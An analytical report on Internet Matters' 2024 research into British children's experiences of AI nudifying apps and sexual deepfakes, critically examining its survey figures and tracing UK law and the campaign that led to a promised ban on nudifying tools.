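# Internet Matters' research on children, nudifying apps and AI-generated sexual deepfakes

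## Nudifying tools and UK law before the report, to summer 2024

Internet Matters' *The new face of digital abuse* (2024) is a report on British children's experiences of AI-generated fake nude images. It draws mainly on a June 2024 survey of parents and children, and its main recommendation is a government ban on the tools that produce such images. Making or supplying those tools has been an offence in the UK since 29 June 2026.

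A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that it convincingly misrepresents a person or event. A nude deepfake shows a real person naked or partly undressed without their consent. A nudifying tool is an app, website or AI model that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a nude deepfake.

### Internet Matters and its 2023 focus groups

Internet Matters is a not-for-profit organisation that advises parents, carers and teachers on children's lives online. The UK's four major broadband providers (BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media) launched it in May 2014, according to the launch announcement from Virgin Media O2. Its backing comes largely from industry. Its web page *Our partners and supporters* describes the partners' "significant support and investment" as critical to its free advice, but gives no sums. Its annual review for 2024/25, *Because children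 deserve a safe digital world* (2025), counts 18 partners, including TikTok, Roblox, Samsung and Tesco Mobile. This funding is relevant to its recommendations to technology companies, though it doesn't obviously favour its funders on this subject. In the deepfakes report, Internet Matters asks every internet provider to check that its parental filters block nudifying sites, because some filters may not.

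Internet Matters' interest in deepfakes grew out of its earlier work on misogyny. *It's really easy to go down that path* (2023) was mostly about the influencer Andrew Tate, but it also covered teenagers and nude pictures. In a survey from May and June 2023, 406 teenagers aged 13 to 16 chose to answer questions about image-based abuse. Between 2% and 4% had personal experience of each of several kinds of abuse, including being the target of a fake nude. Almost half knew of image-based harassment or abuse happening to someone in their social network.

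Then came the focus groups. In August 2023 BMG Research, a research company, ran three of them online for 90 minutes each: one with six girls and non-binary teenagers, one with six boys, and one with eight parents. A recruitment agency found the participants and filled quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. (In 2023 Internet Matters gave the teenagers' ages as 16 to 17. In 2024 it gave them as 15 to 17, without explanation.)

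The girls in particular thought a deepfake might be worse than the leak of a real picture, since the person in a real picture at least knows it exists. "There could literally be one out right now and no one could know," one girl said. Boys brought up bullying and blackmail. Some of them had come across fake nudes of celebrities, but no participant mentioned making or seeing a deepfake of a child. In an article on these discussions, Internet Matters also announced research into generative AI.

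The 2024 report quoted twelve teenagers whose views were by then more than a year old. They explained well why deepfakes frightened them, but their accounts can't show how common deepfakes are. By the time of the report, Internet Matters had a further reason to act, because boys in several schools had made explicit images of their female classmates and hardly anyone had asked families what they thought should happen.

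### How the tools work and whom they harm

A nudifying tool keeps the recognisable parts of a photograph, especially the face, and generates a naked body to go with them. The body is invented, but a teacher or parent may think it is real, which was among the girls' main fears. The models often fail on pictures of boys and men.

Faking a nude picture used to take skill. People did it for years with photo-editing software. The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when a Reddit user posted fake sexual content with female celebrities' faces on the bodies of adult performers. The AI methods of that period, generative adversarial networks and autoencoders, are good at swapping faces and altering existing footage, but they still required a fair amount of technical knowledge. Generative AI models removed most of that requirement because they create new content from a short written instruction.

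Someone who wants to run an image model at home still has to find it, install it and keep it working. In *A Revealing Picture*, a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, Lakatos (2023) argues that websites spare customers this work by running the model for them, so they only have to upload a picture. Custom work on niche forums became an automated business, with free trials, paid credits and rewards for bringing in new users. Lakatos names the spread of capable open-source image models, which anyone may download and adapt, as the main cause. To measure the advertising, he counted posts and comments with referral links to these services on two large social platforms. The total rose from 1,280 in 2022 to more than 32,100 in the first nine months of 2023.

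In August 2024, Internet Matters found that mainstream search engines returned nudifying sites and that the sites had no age checks. Most of the sites prohibited sexual images of children in their terms and conditions, but users could easily get round the safeguards.

Internet Matters describes three ways nude deepfakes harm children. One is abuse by other children, typically when a boy makes a fake nude of a girl at his school and shares it in a group chat. In one Spanish case the victims were dozens of girls, some as young as 12, and the developers of the tools responded that they had meant to "make people laugh". Internet Matters also cites press coverage of a 14-year-old British girl who took her own life after male classmates bullied her and shared fake explicit images.

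Adults also make and trade these images. According to Internet Matters, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that works to remove online child abuse imagery, found 11,108 AI-generated images in one month on a single dark-web forum for such material. Many such images use the likeness of a real child.

The remaining harm is sextortion, the use of intimate images to blackmail someone for money, sexual acts or some other gain. With deepfakes, the victim need never have taken a nude picture, because the blackmailer can start from a photograph on social media. The evidence for this harm is thinner than Internet Matters' wording suggests. It writes that child sextortion mostly affects boys and has links to suicide, but both statements are about sextortion in general, and its source for the second is a Europol paper from 2017, well before today's tools. It gives no count of sextortion cases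 that involved deepfakes. The tools also often fail on pictures of boys, the usual victims of sextortion, which slightly weakens the case that deepfakes add to the problem.

### The law in October 2024

The law on nude deepfakes depended on the age of the person shown. If that person was under 18, the image was child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and it was a crime to make, possess or share it. This applied to realistic AI-generated images as well as photographs. The central statute in England and Wales is the Protection of Children Act 1978, and the courts have interpreted "make" very broadly. The solicitor Reece-Greenhalgh explains in *Deepfakes and the criminal law* that downloading or photocopying an image can count as making it.

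These offences apply to children as well as adults, so a boy who makes a nude deepfake of a classmate commits a crime. Police guidance usually discourages prosecuting children who share nude pictures when there is no sign of abuse, exploitation or malice. A boy who makes a fake nude to humiliate a girl might not qualify for that leniency.

The law on images of adults was newer and narrower. The Online Safety Act 2023 added section 66B to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which made it an offence to intentionally share a photograph or film that shows, "or appears to show", someone in an intimate state, without that person's consent. The words "or appears to show" extend the offence to deepfakes. The penalties are higher if the sharer wants to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acts for sexual gratification. Threatening to share such an image is an offence too, even if the image doesn't exist.

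Making a sexual deepfake of an adult was still legal. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had recommended against criminalising it, arguing that a ban would be hard to enforce and that an offence of sharing such images would cover the most harmful consequences.

Internet Matters writes that producing *consensual* nude deepfakes of adults was not illegal so long as nobody shared them, which wrongly suggests that producing them without consent was illegal. A year earlier, it had expected the Online Safety Bill to criminalise making deepfakes, but the Act as passed did not. The Conservative government later announced an offence of creating them but ran out of time before the 2024 election. Labour promised such an offence in its manifesto, then left it out of that summer's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws.

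Making or supplying an AI model for producing nude deepfakes was not an offence, even when people were using the model to produce CSAM. Internet Matters judged that the Online Safety Act didn't cover these models either.

Making, possessing and sharing nude deepfakes of children were already crimes, so another offence about images would have helped adults but added little for anyone under 18. Yet the images kept appearing in schools and on offenders' forums. Internet Matters supported the campaign for an offence of creating sexual deepfakes of adults, but argued that children needed "a distinct approach", including a ban on nudifying tools and sanctions for the developers who publish them. It also wanted search engines and app stores to stop listing the tools.

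Reece-Greenhalgh's account of the difficulties with a creation offence supports a good practical argument for targeting the tools. Someone can create an image that nobody else ever sees, so the police will mostly find it while searching a device for another reason. They then have to prove that the suspect made the image and didn't just receive it. Many of the people they catch are likely to be teenage boys. A commercial nudifying site, by contrast, has to advertise to stay in business, and whoever runs it would be liable.

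The proposal's weakness is its scope. Internet Matters uses "nudifying tools" and "the AI models used to create CSAM" interchangeably, but they are different things if Lakatos is right that general open-source image models drive the trade. A site that sells fake nudes has one purpose, while the model it runs on may have thousands of lawful users. A ban would have to distinguish between the two, which the 2024 proposal doesn't do.

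### Where the report's borrowed statistics come from

Internet Matters took its figures on the scale of the problem from other organisations, and several no longer match their original sources. The best known is that 98% of deepfakes are sexual and that 99% of those show women. It comes from a 2023 count by Security Hero, a company that publishes advice on identity theft. According to FactCheckNI, a Northern Irish fact-checking organisation that examined the count in February 2026, it was based on 95,820 deepfake videos, 85 dedicated channels and more than 100 websites. Euronews (2023) also reported the 98% as a share of deepfake videos rather than of all deepfakes.

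In one place Internet Matters also describes the 98% as a share of deepfake videos, but the footnote there credits the figure to a different organisation, the campaign group ControlAI. In the foreword and executive summary, Internet Matters presents the 98% as a share of all deepfakes, and it repeats this broader claim on the report's web page without a source. The difference matters because a count of videos leaves out still images, which nudifying tools mostly produce, as well as fake audio and anything pupils send one another privately. Internet Matters also changes "women" to "women and girls", though the finding that FactCheckNI quotes is about women.

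Even for videos, the percentage depends on where researchers look. Security Hero searched deepfake forums, dedicated deepfake sites and popular pornography sites, which were bound to contain a lot of pornography. FactCheckNI accepted the 98% and 99% figures as supported by evidence, and another company using similar methods had found 96% in 2019. So it's fair to say that sexual material dominated the deepfake videos researchers could find and that nearly all of it targeted women, but its exact share of all deepfakes is unknown.

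Security Hero's total of 95,820 deepfake videos online in 2023 looks much less solid. Sjouwerman (2023), in *Exponential Deepfake Porn is Out of Control And a Huge Security Risk*, cites research shared with *WIRED* that found 113,000 sexual deepfake videos uploaded to popular host sites in the first nine months of that year alone. Internet Matters cites an estimate of more than 275,000 sexual deepfake videos on the same page as the 98%, but doesn't mention that this is hard to reconcile with Security Hero's total.

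Internet Matters also misdates a visitor figure. It writes that more than 24 million users visited a sample of 34 nudifying sites "in September 2024 alone", but its source, a Graphika study by Lakatos, is dated 8 December 2023. The correct month is September 2023. The number is right, with 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers according to the web-traffic company Similarweb.

The error makes year-old data look new, in a market that was changing quickly. Traffic may well have been higher by September 2024, but this figure can't show that. It also counts website visits worldwide, so it doesn't show how many visitors were British, how many were children, or how many made an image.

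## The June 2024 survey and what its figures show

In June 2024, the polling company Opinium surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 and 2,000 parents of children aged 3 to 17. Internet Matters describes the survey as nationally representative of the UK. Only children aged 13 and over answered the questions on nude deepfakes, so the best-known results come from part of the children's sample. Internet Matters doesn't publish how many children were in that group. If Opinium surveyed equal numbers of each age, about 556 were 13 or over. The true number is probably close to that, unless Opinium deliberately recruited extra teenagers.

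Internet Matters also doesn't explain any weighting, meaning an adjustment that makes under-represented groups count for more. Nominet, another Opinium client and the company that runs the .uk domain registry, says Opinium weighted the data from a similar survey of 2,018 children in November 2025.

Internet Matters published the statements it used to measure attitudes, but not the questions about what teenagers had seen or done. According to a footnote, the survey called nudifying tools "declothing" apps. It's unclear whether teenagers read a definition of a deepfake before they answered, which matters because many children didn't know the word.

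### What the 13% counts

The survey's headline finding is that 13% of teenagers reported having "had an experience with a nude deepfake". This figure includes anyone who reported at least one of several kinds of contact with nude deepfakes or nudifying tools. Internet Matters charts three kinds, broken down by sex and vulnerability.

| Teenagers aged 13 to 17 | All | Boys | Girls | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
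|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent or received a nude deepfake | 2% | 3% | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| Came across one online | 6% | 10% | 2% | 16% | 5% |
| Used a nudifying tool, or knew someone who had | 5% | 7% | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| Any experience | 13% | 18% | 9% | 25% | 11% |

The 13% combines very different experiences. It would include a boy who made a fake nude of a classmate, a boy who scrolled past a fake picture of an actress, and a girl who has never seen a nude deepfake but knows that someone in her year has a nudifying app.

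Some of the percentages also represent very few people. In a sample of 556, the 2% who had sent or received a nude deepfake would be about eleven teenagers, and the 1% of girls would be about three.

The difference between boys and girls looks real. With around 278 of each, and allowing only for sampling error, the gap is between 3 and 15 percentage points. That's enough to conclude that boys reported more contact, but Internet Matters' claim that they were "twice as likely" to is much less certain. Most of the gap comes from images that teenagers came across online, possibly because boys see more pornography. In a response to a government consultation, Internet Matters (2026) cites a later survey in which 16% of boys and 8% of girls had encountered explicit sexual content.

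Internet Matters counts a child as vulnerable if the child has special educational needs, a diagnosed mental or physical health condition, or an Education, Health and Care Plan, which is a formal plan of extra support. It says that the sample included only "a small number" of these children, without giving the number. The published percentages allow a rough estimate. For 25% of one group and 11% of the other to average out at 13%, the vulnerable group has to be about a seventh of the teenagers, or roughly 80 people. (Because of rounding, it could be anywhere from about 40 to 120.)

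Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, marked results from fewer than 100 people as "indicative only" in one of its surveys. In a group of 80, the 25% figure could easily have been 15% or 35%. The gap between vulnerable children and the rest would probably also appear in a larger survey, though it might be much larger or smaller.

Internet Matters suggests, citing its earlier research, that vulnerability offline may "trigger or amplify" harmful encounters online, such as pressure to share intimate images. That may well be true, but the 25% figure can't show it, because it includes vulnerable children who used a nudifying tool as well as those who received an unwanted image.

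### From 13% to half a million teenagers

Internet Matters converts the 13% into 529,632 teenagers, or four in a class of 30. Dividing 529,632 by 0.13 gives a population of about 4.07 million people aged 13 to 17.

The six-digit figure is far more precise than the survey can support. A published 13% could be anything from 12.5% to 13.5% before rounding, which gives a range of about 509,000 to 550,000. Sampling error adds more uncertainty than rounding does. For a simple random sample of 556, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 556), or about 2.8 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly lie between 10.2% and 15.8%, which is roughly 415,000 to 645,000 teenagers.

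Even this range is a bit optimistic. The formula assumes that every teenager in the country had the same chance of selection, and Internet Matters doesn't explain how Opinium recruited the children. Weighting usually widens the margin too. "Around half a million", which Internet Matters also uses, is a reasonable summary of the estimate. (On the report's web page, Internet Matters makes it "almost half a million", although its own figure is slightly more.)

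The margin also doesn't account for wrong answers. Thorn (2025), an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, warns in its study of young people and nude deepfakes that stigma may lead surveys to undercount these experiences. The undercount is likely to be worst among teenagers who have made or shared a sexual image of a classmate, since they would be admitting to a crime.

Teenagers can also answer wrongly by mistake. Internet Matters reports that 72% of children were unsure or not confident that they could identify a deepfake. A teenager who mistook a convincing deepfake for a real photograph would have said they hadn't seen one. Others may have mistaken a real picture for a fake, which would inflate the count, but undercounting seems the greater risk.

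### A gap in the girls' figures

The girls' results contain an inconsistency that Internet Matters doesn't explain. The figures for the separate kinds of contact are 1%, 2% and 3%, which add up to 6%, yet the "any experience" total is 9%. The total can be smaller than the sum, because a teenager who reports two kinds of contact counts twice in the sum but only once in the total, but it can't be larger. The boys' figures are consistent, with a sum of 20% and a total of 18%.

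Rounding can't explain the gap. Before rounding, the three parts of the girls' total must have added up to less than 7.5%, but a total that rounds to 9% must be at least 8.5%. Either one of the figures is wrong, or the total includes some experience that the chart leaves out.

A missing category seems more likely than a misprint. If the sample had about as many boys as girls, each figure for all teenagers should be close to the average of the boys' and girls' figures. For the three charted kinds of contact, it matches that average exactly. The totals of 18% for boys and 9% for girls average 13.5%, which is close to the published 13%. A girls' total of 6% would give an average of 12%.

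The report might omit a survey question about being the victim of a nude deepfake. In its discussion of vulnerable children, Internet Matters lists "being victim to a nude deepfake image" among the experiences they were more likely to report, but it never gives a figure for this. If Opinium asked teenagers whether someone had made a nude deepfake of them, and the total included their answers, that would explain why the gap appears among girls, who are the usual targets. This is a guess, and it conflicts with Internet Matters' own definition of the total, which doesn't mention victims. The full data tables would show whether it is right, but Internet Matters hasn't published them with the report.

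### No rate for victims or for creators

Internet Matters does not publish how many teenagers were victims of a nude deepfake or how many had made one. A government considering a ban would probably want these two figures most.

None of the charted categories can substitute for them. "Sent or received" counts both a boy who passes an image round and a girl who receives it unasked. "Used a declothing app, or know someone who has used" one combines users with their acquaintances, so if one boy uses a tool and tells four friends, five teenagers can truthfully answer yes. The share who admitted using a tool themselves is therefore at most 5%, and could be far lower.

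Internet Matters nevertheless stated in its press release of 22 October 2024 that boys more often make nude deepfakes, while girls are more often the targets. The claim also appears in its short research summary, but not in the full report, and neither the press release nor the summary gives a number for it. The Independent repeated the claim in an article on the survey.

Internet Matters' *Consultation response form*, a later submission to Ofcom about online harm to women and girls, states that boys are more likely to have used a nudifying tool. It cites the 7% of boys and 3% of girls who had used one *or knew someone who had*. Boys tend to have male friends, so these figures could differ in this way even if only a handful of boys had ever used a tool. The claim is very likely correct, given the school cases in which boys made images of girls, but this survey doesn't establish it.

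Internet Matters also changed its description of the 13% as it repeated the figure. The press release used the careful phrase "had an experience" in its text but "encountered" in its web address. Five weeks later, Meadows (2024), a policy manager at the charity, called for a ban in *Parents and children say* and wrote that half a million children "have already experienced a nude deepfake online". Meadows explained that this included children who had come across one, received one from a friend or used a nudifying app "themselves". This description left out teenagers who only knew someone who had used such an app, although the figure still included them.

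According to the published figures, 6% of teenagers, or about 244,000, had come across a nude deepfake online. Adding everyone who had sent or received one brings the share to at most 8%, or about 326,000. So "half a million" overstates how many teenagers reported encountering an image, unless the part of the total not shown in the chart is large.

### Why teenagers thought a fake could be worse

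Opinium asked teenagers whether they agreed that having a nude deepfake of them created and shared would be worse than having a real nude image shared. According to Internet Matters, 55% agreed, 12% disagreed and 33% were unsure or didn't know. Girls were more likely than boys to agree (60% compared with 51%) and to agree strongly (38% compared with 27%).

Teenagers could also explain their view in their own words, and many of their reasons concerned consent. A 16-year-old girl pointed out that she would have chosen to film a real nude, even if she hadn't chosen for it to spread, whereas "with a deepfake I didn't choose for that image to be created". Others feared that people would believe the image. "People would think it real and it's not something I would do," a 17-year-old boy wrote.

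Some worried about not knowing who had made the picture, or whether one existed at all. A 14-year-old boy wrote, "It would make me feel paranoid, like I had a stalker." Girls added that whoever made the image could change their bodies to humiliate them; one wrote that it "could be cruelly altered".

These answers are persuasive explanations, but Internet Matters doesn't count how often each reason came up. It also includes no reasons from the 12% who disagreed. They may have had good ones, such as that the victim of a fake can at least truthfully say the body isn't theirs.

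The form of the question also matters. People tend to agree with survey statements, especially when they have no firm opinion, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. The statement said that one situation was worse than the other, so a teenager who thought them equally bad had no obvious answer. Strictly speaking, that teenager should have disagreed, but "unsure" may have felt closer.

A better question would have asked which was worse and offered "about the same" as an answer. Only 55% agreed, so correcting for a modest tendency to agree with survey statements would bring the figure below half. Still, more than four times as many teenagers agreed as disagreed, so it's safe to conclude that many of them don't regard a deepfake as the milder kind of abuse. Internet Matters' heading, "Teenagers see nude deepfake abuse as worse", goes further than this, since 45% didn't agree.

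### Support for a ban

In Internet Matters' June 2024 survey, 84% of teenagers and 80% of parents agreed that "declothing apps and websites should be banned for everyone". But 81% of teenagers and 82% of parents also agreed that these tools "should be restricted to those aged 18 and over".

Taken literally, the two statements conflict, since a tool that is illegal for everyone can't also be available to adults. Yet even with the smallest possible overlap between the two groups, about 65% of teenagers and 62% of parents supported both the total ban and the age limit.

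Acquiescence could produce this pattern, but so could a sensible reading of the second statement. Someone who wants the tools banned outright will also want to keep them away from children if a full ban isn't available. Internet Matters reads the answers this way and describes the age limit as what families want "as a minimum", though the printed statement doesn't include those words. Hardly anyone seems to have read the age limit as permission for adults to use the tools. If they had, supporters of a total ban should have rejected it in large numbers, but only 4% of teenagers and 6% of parents disagreed with it.

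Opinium could have separated the two explanations by making people choose between a total ban, an adults-only limit and no new restriction. Without that question, the survey can't show how many parents would have been content with an age limit. The number matters for policy because an age limit would leave the tools legal for adults, including adults who use them on pictures of children.

Still, the support for some restriction is hard to attribute to the wording alone. More than half of each group *strongly* agreed with the ban (57% of teenagers and 52% of parents), and only about one in twenty opposed it. A more neutral question might have lowered the 84% figure, but it would have had to fall by about 34 points to lose the majority.

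People supported a ban on "apps and websites". Opinium didn't ask about the general image models that many nudifying services run on, or whether a ban would be justified if it made things harder for people who use those models lawfully. The result is good evidence of support for closing a site that sells fake nudes, but little evidence of what the public thinks of restricting an open-source model.

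Among parents, 88% also agreed that online services should do more to stop children creating or encountering nude deepfakes, 86% that platforms should remove instructions for making them, and 84% that search engines shouldn't return results for nudifying tools. Each statement proposed action without mentioning a drawback, so a tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised these figures too. Mothers were more supportive than fathers throughout, and the widest gap was over the ban itself, which 85% of mothers and 75% of fathers backed.

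### Awareness and teaching in school

In the survey, 61% of children aged 9 to 17 and 45% of parents didn't know or understand the term "deepfake". Only 6% of children and 15% of parents said they knew "a lot" about deepfakes.

The 61% can't be applied directly to the teenagers who answered the other questions, because it includes children as young as nine. But some of those teenagers must have been unfamiliar with the word, which may partly explain why a third of them were unsure whether a deepfake would be worse than a real image. Only 11% were unsure about the ban, where the statement used the plainer word "declothing".

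Only 11% of teenagers said they had been taught about deepfakes in school, and 6% about nude deepfakes in particular. These figures depend on what pupils remember and on the term their teacher used, so some pupils might not have counted a lesson on "fake AI pictures". Even allowing for that, far more teenagers wanted this teaching than had received it, with 92% agreeing that children should learn about the risks of deepfakes and the same share saying so of nude deepfakes. Among parents, 88% agreed for deepfakes and 86% for nude deepfakes.

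## The campaign for a ban and new evidence, October 2024 to December 2025

Internet Matters called a government ban on nudifying tools "by far the most important action" against nude deepfakes. It wanted the ban during the Parliament elected in July 2024, with sanctions for developers who publish the models, but it didn't specify the sanctions.

It argues for starting with the tools because other remedies come too late. A platform usually removes an image only after someone reports it, and many victims don't know that a fake picture of them exists. By the time a school or the police deal with the boy who made it, the girl's classmates may have seen it, and he may face prosecution. Stopping him from making the picture would protect them both.

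This reasoning applies best to teenagers who act on impulse. A boy who finds a nudifying site through a search engine may well lose interest if the site disappears. An adult offender who runs an open-source model on his own computer probably won't, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. So a ban could help schools a lot and do little about offenders' forums, though Internet Matters presented it as an answer to both.

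### The requests to Ofcom, schools and technology companies

The Online Safety Act already required Ofcom to write guidance on protecting women and girls online, but companies did not have to follow the guidance. Internet Matters asked instead for a statutory code of practice on gendered violence, which Ofcom could enforce, but did not get one. Ofcom published the voluntary guidance on 25 November 2025 and planned to report on how well platforms followed it.

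Internet Matters also wanted Ofcom's illegal harms code, which covers how online services should deal with criminal content, to include measures against sexual abuse between children. It complained that Ofcom's draft documents contained only two passing references to such abuse, although under-18s carried out 52% of reported child sexual abuse offences. (As Internet Matters words it, that share isn't limited to offences online.)

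Ofcom issued the final code in December 2024. The code's best-known measures against child sexual abuse are automatic detection of known images and limits on strangers' contact with children. Neither does much about a new picture that a boy makes of a classmate and sends to their friends, because no database contains it yet and he isn't a stranger.

Internet Matters got part of what it wanted for schools. It had asked for specialists to teach the law and ethics of nude deepfakes from the first years of secondary school. In July 2025 the Department for Education published revised guidance on relationships, sex and health education in England. The guidance covers AI and deepfakes but applies only from September 2026. The government also promised £3 million over two years for teacher training and £5 million to try out lessons from outside organisations.

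Internet Matters also asked for regulators to oversee AI models before they go on the market. Its follow-up article, *A year on* (Lai, 2025), notes that the government introduced powers to examine whether AI models have safeguards against producing CSAM. These powers are weaker than what the charity wanted because they don't require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

Internet Matters' longest list of recommendations was for technology companies. It asked them to remove nudifying tools from search results and app stores, prioritise children's reports of fake nudes, and let parents and teachers report images without opening an account. Apple had already acted against such apps in its App Store, but they were still appearing there in September 2024.

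### From a sympathetic reply to a promised ban

Ministers welcomed the research but did not at first promise any action against the tools. Landi (2024), in *Apps that create deepfake nudes should be banned, says online safety group*, reported that on the day the charity published its findings, Jess Phillips, the minister for safeguarding and violence against women and girls, offered to work with Internet Matters. Phillips also said technology companies, "including those developing nudifying apps", had a responsibility to prevent misuse of their products. She treated nudifying apps as ordinary products that some people misuse, whereas Internet Matters wanted the apps banned.

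The Bishop of St Albans, who sits in the House of Lords, then cited the charity's report and asked the government what plans it had to ban the apps. In its written answer, the government listed the existing offences and repeated Labour's promise to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, but didn't mention the apps (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of St Albans asks about regulation of new technologies*, 2024).

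Jess Asato, a Labour MP who had worked for charities supporting vulnerable women and children, raised the issue in a Commons debate on 26 November 2024, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety* (2024). Asato cited Internet Matters' estimate of half a million children and asked the minister to look at how to ban the apps. "We would not ban the possession of zombie knives without banning their sale," Asato said, referring to a type of large, decorated blade.

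The comparison with knives is memorable but a little loose, because the knife sold is the same object as the knife possessed, while a nudifying tool and a fake nude are different things. Forgery is a closer comparison, because English law covers equipment for making counterfeit banknotes as well as the notes. Asato also wrongly told MPs that creating nude deepfakes of non-consenting adults was already illegal.

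Internet Matters and Asato reinforced each other's efforts. Two days after the debate, Meadows quoted the MP's call for a ban in an article for the charity. Asato used the charity's polling again in Progress' *To Deliver on Targets of Halving VAWG in a Decade* (VAWG stands for violence against women and girls) and in LabourList's *Nudification apps facilitate digital sexual assault* (2025). Both articles report that 84% of teenagers and 80% of parents supported a ban. Internet Matters had also reported that sexual deepfakes grew by over 400% between 2022 and 2023, but the Progress article gives this as growth since 2017.

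In April 2025 the campaign gained a more powerful ally in Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, whose job is to promote children's rights and interests. In a press notice on 28 April, she demanded an immediate and total ban on apps that generate sexually explicit deepfakes of children (Children's Commissioner, 2025). She argued that the technology should be illegal because making such images is already a crime and, as she wrote in the foreword to an accompanying report, "There is no good reason for tools that create naked images of children" (Children's Commissioner, 2025).

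In research by De Souza, the Children's Commissioner, some girls also said they preferred to stay off the internet entirely rather than risk becoming the subject of a fake nude. If that is common, the tools harm many girls who have never been targeted, and a count of victims would miss them.

The Commissioner recommended banning "bespoke" nudifying apps, meaning apps built for that purpose. This partly solves the problem of scope in Internet Matters' proposal, since the ban would not cover general image models. But it does not settle what should happen to a general model that someone has adapted to make fake nudes.

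The government immediately responded by pointing to its plans for an offence covering AI tools designed to create CSAM, according to the BBC's *Call for ban on AI apps creating naked images of children*. That offence, already in the Crime and Policing Bill, addressed part of what Internet Matters had asked for. But it wouldn't obviously cover a site marketed for pictures of adults, even if schoolboys used it on their classmates.

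On 13 May 2025, the government first signalled that it might act on nudifying tools in general, saying in a written answer about the Commissioner's recommendation that it was "actively looking at options" to address the tools themselves. Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2025) reproduces the answer. In the Lords, Baroness Bertin, who had reviewed online pornography for the government, proposed an amendment to ban nudification software outright, which the Commissioner supported.

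On 18 December 2025 the government promised a ban as part of its strategy on violence against women and girls. Its announcement, *Protecting young people online at the heart of new VAWG strategy*, described a new offence of creating or supplying nudifying tools, which would let the police target the companies and individuals behind them. Phillips now said that the apps were "not used for harmless pranks" and that their suppliers would face "real consequences". The government also wanted to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images on their phones, but planned to work with technology companies on this rather than require it.

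### Who can claim credit for the pledge

Several campaigners could claim some credit for the ban. The headline of Internet Watch Foundation's *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025) attributes it to an "IWF campaign", while the text credits months of work by the foundation "and others". The foundation's *Tackling image based abuse*, a briefing for a parliamentary debate on 12 November 2024, had already called on the government to keep nudifying technology from UK users. De Souza, the Children's Commissioner, welcomed a ban "as I have pushed for".

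Internet Matters' influence is easiest to see in the first few weeks, when a minister, a bishop and an MP all responded to its research. The research also gave campaigners their best evidence that the public wanted a ban. There is less evidence of its influence after that. Asato's own amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill in June 2025 were about pornography, not nudifying tools (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Jess Asato contributions to the Crime and Policing Bill 2024-26*). In August 2025, Internet Matters was one of ten child protection groups that wrote to the Home Secretary about the coming strategy, according to Internet Watch Foundation's *Government confirms child sexual abuse and exploitation within scope of VAWG strategy* (2025), but their letter was about whether the strategy would cover child sexual abuse at all.

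The December announcement quotes the Internet Watch Foundation's chief executive and doesn't mention Internet Matters. The May answer came two weeks after the Commissioner's report and responded to a question about her recommendation. That timing suggests that de Souza had more direct influence than Internet Matters, though ministers may already have been considering a ban. It seems fair to credit Internet Matters with helping to put the idea on the agenda, but there's no good evidence that its research changed the government's mind.

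### The November 2025 search test

Internet Matters published new evidence on the same day as the pledge, in an article that still called on the government to ban the tools. Lai describes a November 2025 test of Google, Bing and Yahoo, the three search engines that the charity had examined in 2024. Researchers entered three phrases on a desktop computer and looked mainly at the first page of results, ignoring advertisements. They turned on broadband parental controls and set the search engines' own filters either to blur explicit content or to a moderate level.

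One phrase returned only articles about nudifying tools, and no tools themselves, among the top results on any of the three engines. For the second phrase, the tools made up 8 of 10 results on Google, 8 of 10 on Bing and all 7 on Yahoo. The third returned 9 on Google, 2 on Bing and 2 on Yahoo. Across the second and third phrases, 36 of 54 results were for nudifying tools, and these led to 21 distinct sites.

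None of the 21 sites checked a visitor's age before showing its pages. Ten had pictures of sexualised, undressed women on their home pages. Some stated that users needed the consent of the person in the photograph, but Lai found no check for this in the upload process. Prices started at 10 cents an image, and many sites offered a few images free.

These results are good evidence that someone could easily find the tools in November 2025. They don't show whether access had become easier or harder since 2024, because the earlier report included screenshots and quotations from search results but no count of sites. One result hints at improvement, since the phrase that returned only articles was a slightly longer version of one that had returned tools in 2024. Lai takes the articles as a sign of growing awareness. The search engines may also have pushed the tools down their rankings, or the extra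 word may have changed the results.

The test also used only one set-up, and results can vary with location, device and search history. Many teenagers search on a phone, often over a mobile network, where home broadband controls don't apply. Lai doesn't name the broadband provider or say whether its controls blocked any of the sites researchers tried to open. Those details would have been useful because Internet Matters had asked every provider to check its filters a year earlier, and the four largest providers founded the charity.

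The lack of age checks is the most striking result because the law already required them. Under the Online Safety Act, services that publish pornographic content must use highly effective age checks to keep children out, and Lai writes that this duty covers nudifying sites. In the month of the test, Ofcom fined Itai Tech Ltd, which runs one such site, £50,000 for failing to comply. The Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

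Lai concludes that current legislation "is not fit for purpose". On age checks, the evidence points at least as much to weak enforcement, since Ofcom had fined one company while 21 sites without checks appeared on the first pages of search results. A better argument for a ban is that full enforcement wouldn't have solved the main problem. Itai Tech was fined for letting children in, not for selling fake nudes. A site with a perfect age check could legally have gone on offering its tool to adults, including adults who wanted to use it on a photograph of a child.

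### Later surveys of young people

Surveys published after Internet Matters' report also asked young people about sexual deepfakes. Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People*, published in March 2025. Girlguiding, the British charity for girls, surveyed 2,000 people aged 13 to 18. It timed the survey for Safer Internet Day in February, most likely in 2025, though Verge Magazine's *One in four teens have seen pornographic deepfakes online*, which reports the results, gives no date.

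| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Matters, June 2024 | UK, aged 13 to 17 | Came across a nude deepfake online | 6% |
| Thorn, published March 2025 | US, aged 13 to 20 | Knew a victim of a nude deepfake | About 1 in 8 |
| Thorn, published March 2025 | US, aged 13 to 20 | Had been a victim | About 1 in 17 |
| Girlguiding, probably February 2025 | Aged 13 to 18 | Had seen a pornographic deepfake online | About 1 in 4 |

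Thorn's figure of one in eight, or 12.5%, is close to the any-experience figure of 13% only by coincidence. Thorn counted people who knew a victim, whereas the 13% combines several kinds of contact.

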